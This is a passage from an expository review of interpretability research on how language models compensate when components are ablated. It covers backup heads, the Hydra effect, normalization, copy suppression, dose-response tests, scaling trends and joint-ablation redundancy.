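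The discovery of the backup heads prompted them to add a test for *completeness*. It removes the same set of heads, $K$, from both the circuit $C$ and the full model $M$, and compares the results:

$$\text{incompleteness}(K) = \left|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)\right|$$

Here $F$ is the average logit difference. The circuit is complete if this gap is small for every subset $K$ of it. In the OR gate example, suppose $C$ is the one circuit the researcher found and $K$ is all of $C$. Removing $K$ leaves nothing of $C$, but the full model still works through the second circuit, so the gap is large.

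A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, too many to test one by one. Wang and colleagues tried random subsets, whole classes of heads such as all the name movers, and a greedy search that added heads to $K$ one at a time to make the gap as large as possible. They also tested a simpler circuit with no backup heads or negative name movers. It was about as faithful as the full circuit, but it had large gaps on the random subsets and whole classes, two tests that the full circuit passed.

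The greedy search, however, found large gaps in both. The largest gap for the full circuit was 3.09, or 87% of the intact model's logit difference. The sets the search found usually mixed heads from several classes, and the researchers couldn't explain why those combinations mattered. Including the backup heads fixed the failure they already knew about, but the model still had ways of doing the task that their circuit left out.

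Their third test, *minimality*, checks whether each head in the circuit is needed. A head passes if removing it noticeably changes the circuit's score after some other set of heads has already been removed. A backup head can therefore pass even if ablating it alone has no effect, because the experimenter can ablate the name movers first. All 26 heads passed, although for some of them the change was only about 1% of the original logit difference.

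### Measuring the name movers again

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, removed the same three name movers and measured what every group of heads contributed directly to the logit difference before and after. They used four samples of 96 prompts each. The last component in this table follows by subtraction from their figures:

| Direct contribution | Intact model | Name movers removed | Change |
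|---|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 2.52 | 0 | −2.52 |
| Eight backup heads | 0.57 | 1.68 | +1.11 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | 0.39 | +1.17 |
| MLPs and everything else | 0.26 | 0.22 | −0.04 |
| **Logit difference** | **2.57** | **2.29** | **−0.28** |

The name movers supplied nearly all of the logit difference in the intact model, yet removing them lowered it by only 11%. An experimenter who measured only this drop would underestimate their direct contribution by a factor of nine.

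The backup heads offset 44% of the loss, and the 133 heads outside both groups offset 46%. So the heads that researchers call backups provided less than half of the compensation. Some of the rest probably came from the negative name movers, which are among the 133 and which Wang and colleagues had seen become less negative. Normalization can't account for all of the rest, because multiplying −0.77 by a positive number can't give 0.39.

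The 11% drop is about twice the 5% in the original study, and the choice of ablation may be one reason. Gong and colleagues used zero ablation, which can do extra damage, whereas the original study used mean ablation. But the prompts also differed. The 2026 study used one sentence pattern for its main experiments, and the original used 15, each with the names in either order. The intact model's logit difference was 2.57 on one set of prompts and 3.56 on the other. Applying both kinds of ablation to the same prompts would show how much the choice matters.

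### Ablating whole layers in a larger model

McGrath and colleagues looked for compensation in a 32-layer model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. It has 7 billion parameters, more than 50 times as many as GPT-2 small. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", which it should complete with "baseball". They ablated entire attention or MLP layers at the last position in the prompt. Their score was the logit of the word that the intact model ranked highest, minus the average logit of the whole vocabulary.

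The experiment has three steps:

1. Run the intact model and record the output of every layer. Convert each output into its contribution to the logits, a step called *unembedding*. This gives the direct effect of each layer.
2. Ablate one layer by resampling, and let all the later layers recompute. The change in the score, averaged over 15 replacement prompts, is the total effect.
3. Unembed all the later layers again in the ablated run, and compare their direct effects with those in the intact run.

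The sum of the changes in the third step is the *compensatory effect* of ablating layer $m$:

$$\mathrm{CE}_m = \sum_{l\ \text{after}\ m}\left(\mathrm{DE}_l^{\text{ablated}} - \mathrm{DE}_l^{\text{intact}}\right)$$

For most layers and prompts, the total effect of ablating a layer was smaller than the layer's direct effect, even though ablation removes the layer's own contribution and can also deprive later layers of information they need. The two measures were only weakly correlated, except in the late layers. Early layers had large total effects and almost no direct effect, because their outputs matter mainly as inputs to later layers. In the last few layers, nearly all of the effect was direct, because few or no layers follow them.

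The third step shows where the compensation came from. In one example, after the researchers ablated attention layer 18, attention layer 20 contributed much more to the right answer, while the other attention layers barely changed. The Hydra effect, in its narrow sense, is when one attention layer makes up for another in this way.

The late MLP layers compensated differently. In the intact model, they lower the logit of the highest-ranked word, and they lower it more when an attention layer has raised it more. Ablating the attention layer leaves them less to cancel, which offsets part of the loss. McGrath and colleagues call this cancelling *erasure*, and they contrast it with self-repair in a toy model with output $y = x + f$, where $x$ normally equals the input $u$:

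$$f = -x \quad \text{(erasure)}, \qquad f = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } x = u \\ u & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \quad \text{(self-repair)}$$

Setting $x$ to 0 has no total effect under either erasure or self-repair. With erasure, $y$ was already 0, while with self-repair, $y$ stays at $u$ because $f$ supplies what $x$ no longer does. Unit B in the first toy model of a compensating network could have worked either way, and the Chinchilla model does both.

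To measure the compensation, the researchers fitted a straight line for each layer, relating its direct effect on each prompt to the compensation that followed its ablation. A slope of 1 would mean full compensation. The slope was below 1 for every attention layer after the 13th, and it reached 0.7 at the middle layers, where compensation was strongest. This is the 70% mentioned earlier.

The line fit best at layer 23, where it explained 92% of the variance. The compensation there was very predictable, but the 92% does not measure how much of the loss was restored. The fit is also poor evidence that other attention layers took over, because the MLPs accounted for more of the response when deeper layers were ablated, and for almost all of it at layer 23. The compensation at that layer was mostly a reduction in how much the MLPs erased.

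Compensation can also change how layers rank, because some layers lost a larger share of their effect to it than others. Ranking layers by the total effect of ablating them can therefore place a heavily compensated layer below one with a smaller direct effect. McGrath and colleagues had encountered this problem while building an automatic method that finds circuits by repeated ablation. They note that total effects still carry some information for such methods, because the compensation is usually incomplete.

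### Possible causes of the compensation

Networks don't have layers ablated in ordinary use, so it is puzzling that they can compensate when one is removed. Wang and colleagues suspected that the cause was dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it learns not to depend too heavily on any of them. But the Chinchilla model was trained without any form of dropout and still compensated. This shows that compensation can arise without dropout, and McGrath and colleagues say it disproves the dropout hypothesis. Dropout may still have strengthened the backup heads in GPT-2 small, however. Training two copies of the same model, one with dropout and one without, would be a more direct test.

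They suggest that training may produce a "natural dropout", in which an update occasionally breaks one component. A network with substitutes would suffer less from this, so training might favour it. They stress that this is conjecture. They also mention a proposal that compensation comes from *superposition*, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so features overlap.

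Erasure may offset part of the damage from an ablation even if nothing in training rewarded coping with damage. Wang and colleagues speculated that negative name movers hedge the model's predictions, which would limit the loss when a confident answer is wrong. A component that lowers confidence in this way would lower it less once an ablation had already made the answer less confident.

The ablation itself might also cause some of the response. McGrath and colleagues prefer resampling to zeros because each replacement is an output that the layer actually produces. But that output comes from another prompt, so its combination with the rest of the network is still unnatural. The replacement could also contain a different athlete's sport, in which case a later layer might be reacting to conflicting information rather than to the absence of the original. Averaging over several replacements doesn't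 rule this out, and the researchers leave open the question of what the compensating heads react to.

Evidence suggests that the compensation by backup heads in GPT-2 small does not depend on one kind of replacement. Gong and colleagues used a method they call conditional co-ablation, which ranks heads by how much more they matter once the name movers are gone. Whether they used zeros, averages, resampled outputs, or random values with a realistic mean and spread, a randomly chosen backup head outranked a randomly chosen other head at least 94% of the time. The response was also gradual. Weakening the name movers by a quarter increased the size of the backup heads' outputs by about 4%, and removing them entirely increased it by 15%. An abrupt reaction to one strange value would not produce this gradual increase, although the researchers still had to interfere with the network to see it.

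It is also unclear how far the results generalise. The work on backup heads covers one kind of sentence, and the Chinchilla study covers one model completing short factual statements. Because that study ablated entire layers, it can't show whether the same few heads compensate on every prompt. It also can't show whether they restore only the answer's logit or also the information that later layers would have received from the ablated layer.

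## Experiments on what compensates inside a network

Rushing and Nanda tested whether compensation also occurs on ordinary text by running Pythia-1B on a million tokens from The Pile, its training dataset. They replaced the output of one attention head at a time with that head's output on unrelated text (resample ablation) and measured self-repair in the logit of the correct next token.

### Single heads on ordinary text

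For many heads, removing the head lowered the logit by less than the head's direct effect. Rushing and Nanda found the same in the later layers of other models, including GPT-2 and Llama. A head usually contributes much on only a few tokens, so they compared the two on the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. Compensation was usually partial, so removing a head still did small but noticeable damage.

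Compensation varied widely around these averages. In Pythia-410M, the rest of the network could compensate almost fully for the loss of a head on one token and hardly at all for the loss of the same head on another. On some tokens the compensation exceeded the direct effect, so removing a helpful head improved the prediction. For one head, L20H14, the size of the direct effect was almost unrelated to the size of the loss. McGrath and colleagues had found a similarly weak relationship when they ablated whole layers, and Rushing and Nanda had suspected that the reason was removing so much at once. The relationship was just as noisy for single heads, so the 70% compensation in the middle layers of the Chinchilla model is not a general rule.

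The self-repair score is also a net figure. Later components that depend on information from the ablated head work less well without it, and this extra damage counts as negative repair. A score near zero could therefore mean either that nothing responded or that repair and extra damage cancelled out.

### Normalization rescales what is left

Some of the heads with partial losses were in the last layer of Pythia-1B. This model runs each layer's attention and MLP in parallel, so no later head or MLP could compensate for a last-layer head. That leaves only the final normalization, which divides the residual stream by its size, $\sigma$.

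If ablation changes the size from $\sigma$ to $\sigma'$, the logit of the correct token changes by

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{\sigma}{\sigma'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{\sigma}{\sigma'}\,\Delta\mathrm{DE}$$

Suppose the logit is 10, the head contributed 0.5 of it, and the stream shrinks so that $\sigma/\sigma'$ is 1.02. The first term adds 0.20 and the second subtracts 0.51, so the logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.50. Dividing by the smaller $\sigma'$ offsets 38% of the loss. If the logit were 30, the first term would be 0.60 and the logit would rise by 0.09, so normalization alone can more than offset the loss.

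Removing a component tends to shrink the residual stream because components' outputs often point in similar directions. When a head strongly supports the correct token, other components usually do too, so removing one shortens the sum of their outputs. Rushing and Nanda checked this on a last-layer head in Pythia-160M, using the tokens where the head mattered most. The stream shrank on 91% of those tokens with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation.

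Rescaling multiplies the logits by a common factor, so it makes the model more confident without changing which token ranks first or restoring any of the information that the head supplied. It also affects a logit difference less than a single large logit. The average logit difference on the IOI task is 3.56, so a ratio of 1.02 adds only about 0.07.

Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalization makes up for about 30% of a head's direct effect, averaged over many layers. Elsewhere they describe the 30% as a share of self-repair, which is a different quantity. For example, if self-repair offset 60% of the direct effect, normalization's 30% would be half of the repair. They capped the share at 0% and 100% on each token to avoid extreme values, and they advise treating the result as a sign that the mechanism exists, not as a precise measurement.

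### Neurons that stop erasing

McGrath and colleagues found that late MLP layers cancel part of what earlier components write, and cancel less after an ablation. Rushing and Nanda called this reduction *anti-erasure* and traced it to individual neurons. An MLP layer's output is the sum of its neurons' outputs, so each neuron has its own direct effect.

One experiment ablated L10H11, an attention head just before the final MLP layer of Pythia-160M, and selected the 2% of tokens on which that layer compensated most. It then examined the neuron that compensated most on each token. In most cases, this neuron lowered the correct logit in the intact model and lowered it less after the ablation. The MLP layer as a whole usually raised the correct logit, so measuring only the layer would have missed the neuron that was lowering it.

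A few neurons often account for much of the compensation. On more than 40% of the selected tokens in Llama-7B, a single neuron out of the 11,008 in the final MLP layer restored at least 10% of the ablated head's direct effect. Different neurons compensate on different text. In the Pythia-160M experiment, no neuron was among the ten strongest compensators on more than 16% of tokens.

Unlike normalization, anti-erasure has no estimate of its share of the total compensation. Rushing and Nanda considered calculating one but decided that small changes to the experiment could alter it too much. Picking the largest responses from thousands of neurons also makes a few neurons look more important than they are. They suspect that about 40% of the neurons in the final layer change slightly when a head is ablated, with increases and decreases that largely cancel. The compensation from the strongest few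 can therefore add up to more than the layer's total.

### Copy suppression

Attention heads can also lower the score of a likely answer. McDougall and colleagues described such a head in 2023: L10H7 in GPT-2 small, one of the two negative name movers in the IOI circuit. They called its behaviour *copy suppression*. On the IOI sentence, it works in three steps:

1. Earlier heads write "Mary" into the residual stream at the end of the sentence.
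2. The suppressing head uses this prediction to decide where to attend, and attends to the earlier "Mary" in the text.
3. Its output lowers the logit of the word it attended to.

Ablating the name movers weakens the prediction, so the suppressing heads attend less to "Mary" and subtract less from its logit. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues, 2026) cites a further test by McDougall and colleagues, who replaced the name movers' signal in the suppressing heads' input with a baseline value. This made the heads attend about equally to the two names.

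This could also explain why L10H7 began to support the right name when Wang and colleagues ablated the name movers. If the remaining signal favours "John", the head lowers the logit for "John" instead, which raises the logit difference.

Copy suppression leaves a recognisable pattern in a head's weights. To find it, Gupta and colleagues take a random sample of 2,048 tokens and check whether predicting a token makes the head attend to that token, and whether attending to a token lowers that token's logit. They can therefore identify suppressing heads without first ablating anything.

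### A straight line or a switch

In both anti-erasure and copy suppression, a component that already suppresses the answer suppresses it less when the answer weakens. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that this explains self-repair more generally. They argue that ablation reduces suppression that was already active, and that no backup has to switch on.

One ablation can't settle the question. In the earlier toy model, unit B writes $1.9 - 0.7a$, where $a$ is what unit A writes. Suppose instead that B has a threshold: it writes 0.5 as long as A writes at least 0.75, and 1.9 otherwise. The two rules agree at both ends:

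| A writes | B with the straight-line rule | Output | B with the threshold rule | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 0.50 | 2.50 | 0.50 | 2.50 |
| 1.5 | 0.85 | 2.35 | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| 1.0 | 1.20 | 2.20 | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| 0.5 | 1.55 | 2.05 | 1.90 | 2.40 |
| 0 | 1.90 | 1.90 | 1.90 | 1.90 |

The rules give the same result for the intact model (first row) and the full deletion (last row), so an experimenter who compares only these two can't distinguish the rules. Their results differ when A is weakened by degrees.

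Ahmad and colleagues studied Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. The models judged whether statements were true or false, and each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact it asserted. In each model, one or two neurons carried much of the signal that separated true from false. Giving these *core* neurons the values they had on the partner statement removed 53% to 57% of the model's preference for the right answer.

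The researchers then set the core to intermediate values. If $a(x)$ is a core neuron's activation on a statement and $a(x')$ its activation on the partner, a *dose* $\lambda$ sets it to

$$a(\lambda) = \frac{1+\lambda}{2}\,a(x) + \frac{1-\lambda}{2}\,a(x')$$

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron's value unchanged, 0 sets it halfway between its values on the two statements, and −1 sets it to its value on the partner statement. At each dose, they measured how much later units contributed to the right answer. Most of these units were single MLP neurons, and the rest were mainly parts of attention heads. They had chosen the units in advance because the units' weights make words such as "true", "false" and "fake" more or less likely.

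They fitted a straight line to each unit's contribution at doses of 1, 0 and −1:

$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

Of the 81 units that the core could affect, 68 had a slope $\gamma$ reliably different from zero. The slope was negative for 52 of these, so they helped the right answer more, or hurt it less, as the core's signal weakened. Ahmad and colleagues call these units *counterweights*. The other 16 passed the core's signal on, so weakening the core weakened them too, which added to the damage.

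The researchers then tested the lines at doses of ½ and −½, which they had not used for fitting. The median error was 9% of a unit's range. Strong counterweights therefore don't stay flat until the dose reaches a shared threshold and then jump.

### What the straight lines leave open

Ahmad and colleagues say that the figure of 68 counts units with a reliable slope, not units whose response is exactly straight. They also report that other smooth shapes did better than a straight line. A gentle curve through the same three points predicted the half doses with about a sixth of the line's squared error. The curvature was small, though, and most responses levelled off past a dose of −1.

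The measurements are also averages over 478 to 598 pairs of statements, depending on the model. If a unit switched on abruptly, but at a different dose for each pair, its average response would still rise gradually. Plotting the response for each pair separately would show whether this happens.

A unit can also follow a straight line without opposing the answer. Unit B's line has a negative slope, yet the unit adds to the output in every row of the table. Some of the 52 counterweights are like this. For example, by its fitted line, one attention direction in Mistral supports the right answer by 0.22 in the intact model, 0.30 at a dose of 0 and 0.39 at −1. Calling this a partial backup is as reasonable as calling it opposition.

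Ahmad and colleagues also tested GPT-2 small on the IOI task, using L9H6 and L9H9 as the core. Of the ten circuit heads in later layers, seven followed a line, all with negative slopes. L10H7 had the steepest slope, at −0.89, and the backup head L11H2 had the next steepest, at −0.13. The effect in L10H7 is clearly a release of suppression. The term "counterweight" fits the backup heads less well, because Gong and colleagues found that the eight backups together already supported the correct name in the intact model.

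One of the three exceptions, the negative name mover L11H10, had a curved response. The response became nearly straight when the researchers added L10H7 to the core, so the curve probably came from L10H7's response to the same change. The other two exceptions barely responded. Seven heads in one circuit are a small sample, and which heads pass depends somewhat on the analysis. With a different reference value for the measured heads, all ten passed. When the researchers refitted the lines without the intact model, two of the later heads no longer passed, and one head that the core cannot reach passed.

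The weights provide some evidence that the connection exists before any ablation. Units whose input weights more closely matched the core's output tended to have steeper slopes, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82 in the four models. But a backup that switched on when the core stopped producing output would also need to receive that output, so its weights could match too. The weights also don't show whether the slope is positive or negative.

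Ahmad and colleagues found that normalization explained at most 4.5% of the compensation, far less than Rushing and Nanda's 30%. The figures are compatible because the experiments differ. Ahmad and colleagues audited one prominent counterweight in each of three models, and the 4.5% came from a dose far beyond the partner's value. Within the natural range of doses, normalization explained at most 0.6%. The audit also replaced one signal with another, which doesn't necessarily shrink the residual stream as deletion usually does. The researchers say their audit doesn't apply to deletion.

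They concede that they haven't ruled out a component that is unaffected by the core in the intact model and becomes active only after an ablation. They didn't find one among the units they tested, but they tested only one true/false task and selected units by vocabulary. Their results are strong evidence that much apparent repair comes from connections already active in the intact model, but weaker evidence that no component acts as a backup.

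### Heads that contribute more after ablation

Gupta and colleagues separate released suppression from other responses in the IOI task. They ablate *retrieval heads*, which attend to the right name and raise its logit, as name movers do. For each ablation they calculate

$$H = D - R - B - N$$

Here $D$ is the direct contribution that the ablated heads lose, and $H$ is the fall in the logit difference. The gap between them is the total repair, which has three parts. $R$ is the reduction in suppression by copy-suppression heads, $B$ is the change in the direct contributions of all other heads and MLP layers, and $N$ is the effect of the final normalization.

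In the intact GPT-2 XL model, the copy-suppression heads lowered the logit difference by 0.41. Ablating the ten strongest retrieval heads reduced this suppression by 0.32. Other heads and MLP layers contributed another 0.51 to the total repair of 0.97, which leaves about 0.14 for normalization. When the researchers ablated twenty or more heads, the other components responded by at least twice as much as the suppression fell.

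Copy suppression therefore provides about a third of the repair here. The 0.51 can't all be attributed to backup heads, because $B$ would also include an MLP neuron that erases less, or a suppressing head that the weight test missed. Clearer evidence comes from the backup heads in GPT-2 small, whose combined contribution nearly tripled when Gong and colleagues removed the name movers. Stopping a subtraction can bring a head's contribution up to zero, but it can't increase one that was already positive.

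The backup heads' outputs also grew gradually as the name movers weakened, which agrees with the straight lines that Ahmad and colleagues found. Ahmad's group therefore disagrees with the backup account partly over what to call a head that adds a little in the intact model and steadily more as other heads weaken.

Another experiment by Gupta and colleagues suggests that backup heads and copy-suppression heads respond to different signals. In Pythia models, they removed the retrieval heads' output from the input of selected later heads but left it in place for every other component. The copy-suppression heads subtracted less, as they do after a full ablation. The backup heads' contributions barely changed or fell slightly, although they should have risen if the retrieval heads' direct output were all that suppressed them. The backup heads apparently respond to changes that reach them through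 other components.

Rushing and Nanda propose a mechanism that would produce such a response. Under their *iterative inference* hypothesis, each layer improves the current guess at the next token. An early component signals that a name needs copying, the first suitable head copies it, and a later signal marks the copying as done. If the first head is missing, the original signal is still present when the next suitable head runs. That head would then act as a backup, even if training had never rewarded the network for compensating for damage.

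Some evidence fits this. The backup heads in GPT-2 small also copy names in ordinary text, without any ablation. On IOI prompts, they start to copy names when they receive the residual stream that the name movers normally read. Rushing and Nanda found a head in GPT-2 medium that contributes less when its own output is added back into its input, as if it were suppressed once its task was done. But they also noticed that previous-token heads and induction heads didn't seem to have substitutes. They suggest that some tasks may be too basic, or take too much computation, for several layers to perform in turn.

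### Compensation in larger models

Gupta and colleagues compared six Pythia models, from 410 million to 12 billion parameters, all trained on the same data in the same order. The ten strongest heads contribute different amounts in different models, so the researchers compared ablations that removed the same direct contribution, 0.5 logits.

In the smallest model, the network restored about 0.55 and ended up slightly better than before. In the largest model, a loss of 0.38 remained, so the network restored only about 0.12.

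They then repeated the comparison on 2,000 new prompts, aiming for a larger loss of about 0.86. They chose the heads and the strength of the ablation on other prompts beforehand, so the actual losses varied a little:

| Model | Direct loss | Released suppression | Other heads | MLP layers | Normalization | Loss at the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.17 | −0.01 | 0.12 | −0.07 |
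| 1B | 0.80 | −0.05 | 1.11 | −0.09 | 0.05 | −0.23 |
| 1.4B | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.00 | 0.03 | −0.03 |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.48 |
| 6.9B | 0.83 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.56 |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.58 |

The three smaller models compensated for the whole loss, and the three larger ones for less than 55% of it. The drop is closer to a step between 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters than to a steady decline. Among the smaller models, the 410M model relied mainly on released suppression, while the other two relied almost entirely on other heads. In the 1B model, a single head provided most of the positive response.

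Gupta and colleagues tested whether these responses protect the answer by holding the responding heads at their outputs from the intact model. This increased the loss in logit difference in every Pythia model. In the 12B model, the loss grew by 0.30, although all the other heads together had added only 0.07 to the logit difference. Large models therefore still have heads that protect the answer, but changes in other heads may cancel much of their effect. The researchers haven't tested whether this cancelling explains the difference between small and large models. Gong and colleagues ran similar freezing tests on GPT-2 small.

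Compensating components can also hide one another's importance. In the 1B model, holding the main responding head fixed increased the loss by only 0.10, although other heads had contributed 1.11. Holding the copy-suppression heads fixed as well increased it by 1.04. This is probably because the responding head normally keeps the answer strong, so suppression doesn't fall. When that head is held fixed, the answer weakens and the copy-suppression heads compensate by suppressing it less.

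Released suppression declines partly because the larger model has less to release. In the intact 410M model, the two copy-suppression heads lower the logit difference by about 1.1, compared with 0.2 in the 12B model. Gupta and colleagues suspect that small models overshoot in earlier layers and that later layers correct for it. They converted the residual stream after each layer into logits, as if that layer were the last. In the four smaller models, the preference for the right name over the wrong one rose above its final value and then fell, whereas in the two largest it was highest at the end. However, the overshoot disappeared when they compared the right name with the average of all other tokens instead of with the wrong name.

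In OPT, another family of language models, the share of the loss that released suppression did not offset, measured at a direct loss of 0.5, grew across four sizes from 125 million to 6.7 billion parameters. In the largest model, the suppressing heads subtracted slightly more after the ablation than before. This comparison leaves out the response of other components. A separate experiment included it by damaging retrieval heads through *quantization*, which stores weights at lower precision. The share of the direct loss that reached the output rose from 41% in the smallest OPT model to 98% in the largest. In Pythia it rose from 55% to 91%, though not steadily.

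All of these results come from IOI sentences and one trained model per size. The error estimates account for variation between prompts, but not between models of the same size. Size is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model compensated strongly in its middle layers. However, that study ablated whole layers on factual prompts, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

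### Whether the ablation causes the response

Ablation can put a network in a state that no text would produce. Rushing and Nanda first assumed that models were repairing themselves, but after finding the effect of normalization, they now think that many cases of self-repair could be side effects of unnatural values. Zero ablation is the most likely to cause these side effects because it changes the size of the residual stream the most. Zeroing the output of one last-layer head sometimes raised the correct logit, even though the head had been increasing it and only normalization could respond to the change.

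Another problem Ahmad and colleagues identify is that standard ablations remove different amounts of signal on different prompts. Suppose a core neuron has an activation of 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner. Its average is 4, which corresponds to a dose of 0. An activation of 0 corresponds to a dose of −2 on the true statement, so setting the neuron to zero pushes it past the value that means "false" instead of making it neutral. Resampling from similar statements gives 6 or 2, so it changes nothing about half the time and reverses the signal the other half.

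Mean ablation is neutral on average but can be extreme for individual prompts. In the true/false experiments, it reached a dose of 5.1 for pairs of statements on which the neuron's activations were almost the same. In the IOI circuit, it fell outside the natural range on 8% of pairs for L9H9 and on 40% for L9H6. Some of the noise that Rushing and Nanda observed may therefore come from the ablation, because a component that responds in proportion to the dose varies with it.

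Li and Janson's optimal ablation replaces a component's output with the constant that increases the loss least, but this doesn't prevent compensation. The constant still removes the component's information about the particular prompt, and later components can still compensate. Because the loss is measured after they do, the method could select a constant that the rest of the network compensates for especially well, which would make the component look even less important.

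Rushing and Nanda suggest holding the normalization factor at its original value during an ablation. This removes the rescaling, but heads and neurons can still respond. Rushing and Nanda also suggest using path patching instead of replacing a component's whole output. Ahmad and colleagues choose the dose, which keeps the ablated unit within its natural range, but the unit and the rest of the network may still be in a combined state that no prompt would produce.

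Several results make it unlikely that unnatural replacement values cause all of the compensation. In the 410M Pythia model, Gupta and colleagues quantized the ten strongest retrieval heads instead of deleting them, so the heads still ran but with less precise weights. Their direct contribution fell by 1.70, but the logit difference fell by only 0.54. The quantization was deliberately crude, so these figures don't predict how a carefully compressed model would behave. Ahmad and colleagues found responses at doses between two values that the neuron takes on real statements. Gong and colleagues' method still identified the backup heads with four different replacement values. These findings suggest that much of the compensation is a response to losing the signal, and that a poorly chosen replacement can add to it or exaggerate it.

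## Experiments that remove several units together

Recording how a network responds to an ablation shows which components compensate, but not how much performance would drop if they didn't. To measure that, researchers can remove a unit together with its suspected substitutes and compare the resulting drop with the sum of the drops from removing each one alone. This comparison needs controls, because removing many units can also damage a model for reasons unrelated to redundancy.

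### Six neurons that each look unimportant

In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) searched the language model Llama-3.1-8B for small groups of neurons that work together. For each of ten million prompts, they used gradients to estimate which five neurons in each layer most influenced the next token. They then linked neurons that kept appearing together and split the resulting network into thousands of groups. One group contains six neurons, each in a different layer, that promote words starting with a vowel after "an".

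They measured damage by *KL divergence*, which is 0 when an ablation leaves the next-token probabilities unchanged and grows as they move away from the original values. If the intact model were certain of a word, a KL divergence of 0.06 would mean the ablation had lowered that word's probability to 94%, and 4.56 would mean it had lowered it to about 1%.

To study how the six neurons share the work, Shilov and colleagues ablated all the other MLP neurons in the same six layers, except four that are influential on a large share of all prompts. They then tested all 64 combinations of the six neurons on 100 prompts. The table shows some of the averages:

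| Neurons kept | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06–0.07 |
| Only those in layers 5 and 14 | 0.07 |
| Only those in layers 5 and 12 | about 0.2 |
| Only the one in layer 14 | 0.68 |
| All except those in layers 5 and 14 | 0.65 |
| All except those in layers 5, 12 and 14 | 2.20 |
| None | 4.56 |

Single ablation is most misleading about the layer 14 neuron. Adding that neuron while the rest of the group is absent produces most of the group's effect, lowering the KL divergence from 4.56 to 0.68, yet removing it from the complete group makes almost no difference. Shilov and colleagues call this pattern *redundant voting*, because the neurons make unequal contributions that can partly replace one another.

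Measuring damage by KL divergence exaggerates the gap somewhat. For small changes in the logits, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the change, so removing six equal contributions that add up would do about 36 times the damage of removing one. Here, removing all six together does hundreds of times the damage of removing one, which is probably too much for the squaring alone to explain.

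The choice of prompts also guaranteed a large joint effect, because on all 100 prompts removing the group did substantial damage and keeping it preserved the prediction. It did not force the single effects to be small. The researchers also ablated the six neurons in the otherwise intact model on 8,000 prompts ending in "an" that they had not selected by these criteria. The median KL divergence was 4.99, whereas ablating six random neurons left most predictions nearly unchanged.

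Other groups have less redundancy. One set of seven neurons helps the model copy a name from earlier in the text, and removing a single neuron in layer 23 raises the KL divergence from 0.05 to 7.37. An experimenter ablating one neuron at a time would have found it easily.

### Heads that change an answer only as a group

Vision-language models read images as well as text. Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, gave these models pictures of recoloured objects, such as a blue strawberry, and asked what colour a strawberry usually is. They used activation patching to find heads that favour the remembered colour over the colour in the picture. They then set these heads' outputs to zero and counted how often the answer flipped from "red" to "blue".

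In Qwen-VL 7B, zeroing all 21 such heads flipped 68.4% of the answers, but zeroing any single head flipped at most 9.4%. Of the answers that flipped, 85.5% did so only when more than one head was zeroed. In PaliGemma 3B, zeroing the group of 8 heads flipped 95.9% of the answers, and only 35.3% of those required zeroing more than one head. Zeroing just one of the heads flipped 58.7% of all the answers.

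These percentages don't establish redundancy, because an answer either flips or doesn't. Suppose "red" leads "blue" by 3.0 logits and each of 21 heads contributes 0.2 to that lead. Removing any one head leaves "red" in front, while removing all of them lowers the lead by 4.2 and flips the answer, even though the effects only add up. Lietzow and colleagues found that ablating single heads reduced the lead by 0.2 to 1.7 logits when the answer stayed the same. To test for redundancy, they would have to compare the sum of these reductions with the reduction from ablating the whole group. The difference between the two models may also partly reflect group size, since an effect can be spread across more heads in a group of 21 than in a group of 8.

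Their controls show that the damage is specific. When the models were asked what colour the strawberry in the picture is, zeroing the same heads changed only 2.4% of the answers in Qwen-VL 7B and 0.8% in PaliGemma 3B, so the models could still name colours. The researchers also zeroed heads that oppose the patched answer, which flipped 0.5% and 5.8% of the answers to the original question. But those groups had only 8 and 2 heads, so this comparison does not control for the number of heads removed.

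### How to calculate the gap

Ye (2026), in *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, trained small transformers to sort lists of numbers and tested them on longer lists than those in training. Each model had 16 attention heads and 4 MLP layers. Some of these 20 components had large gradients, but removing one of them lowered accuracy by only 3.1 percentage points, averaged over ten models, while removing them together lowered it by 43.8. Ye reports this as 14 times the damage that the single removals predict.

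That ratio divides the joint loss by the loss from one component, but it should divide by the sum of the single losses. Ye doesn't state how many components each joint removal included, but counts 35 heads of this kind across the ten models, an average of 3.5 per model. If those were the heads removed, the single losses would add up to about 11 points, and the joint loss would be about 4 times as large. In a separate test, removing only the two most extreme components lowered accuracy by 25.4 points, also about 4 times the 6.2 points expected from two average components.

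Even a ratio of 4 may be too high. Ye selected these components partly because their single effects were small, so measurement errors would tend to make the average single effect too low. A list also counts as correct only if every number is in the right place, so several small errors can together have a large effect on accuracy. The results varied widely between models. In one, removing the components together lowered accuracy by 14 points, compared with an average of 9 for single removals. In another, joint removal lowered accuracy from 73% to zero, although single removals had slightly improved it. Ye did not remove random sets of the same size for comparison, and removing several of only 20 components might do great damage whichever ones they were.

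Gong and colleagues made the comparison more carefully on the IOI task, using the logit difference and the sums of the single losses.

| Heads removed | Sum of single losses | Joint loss |
|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Eight backup heads | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All eleven | 0.67 | 1.30 |

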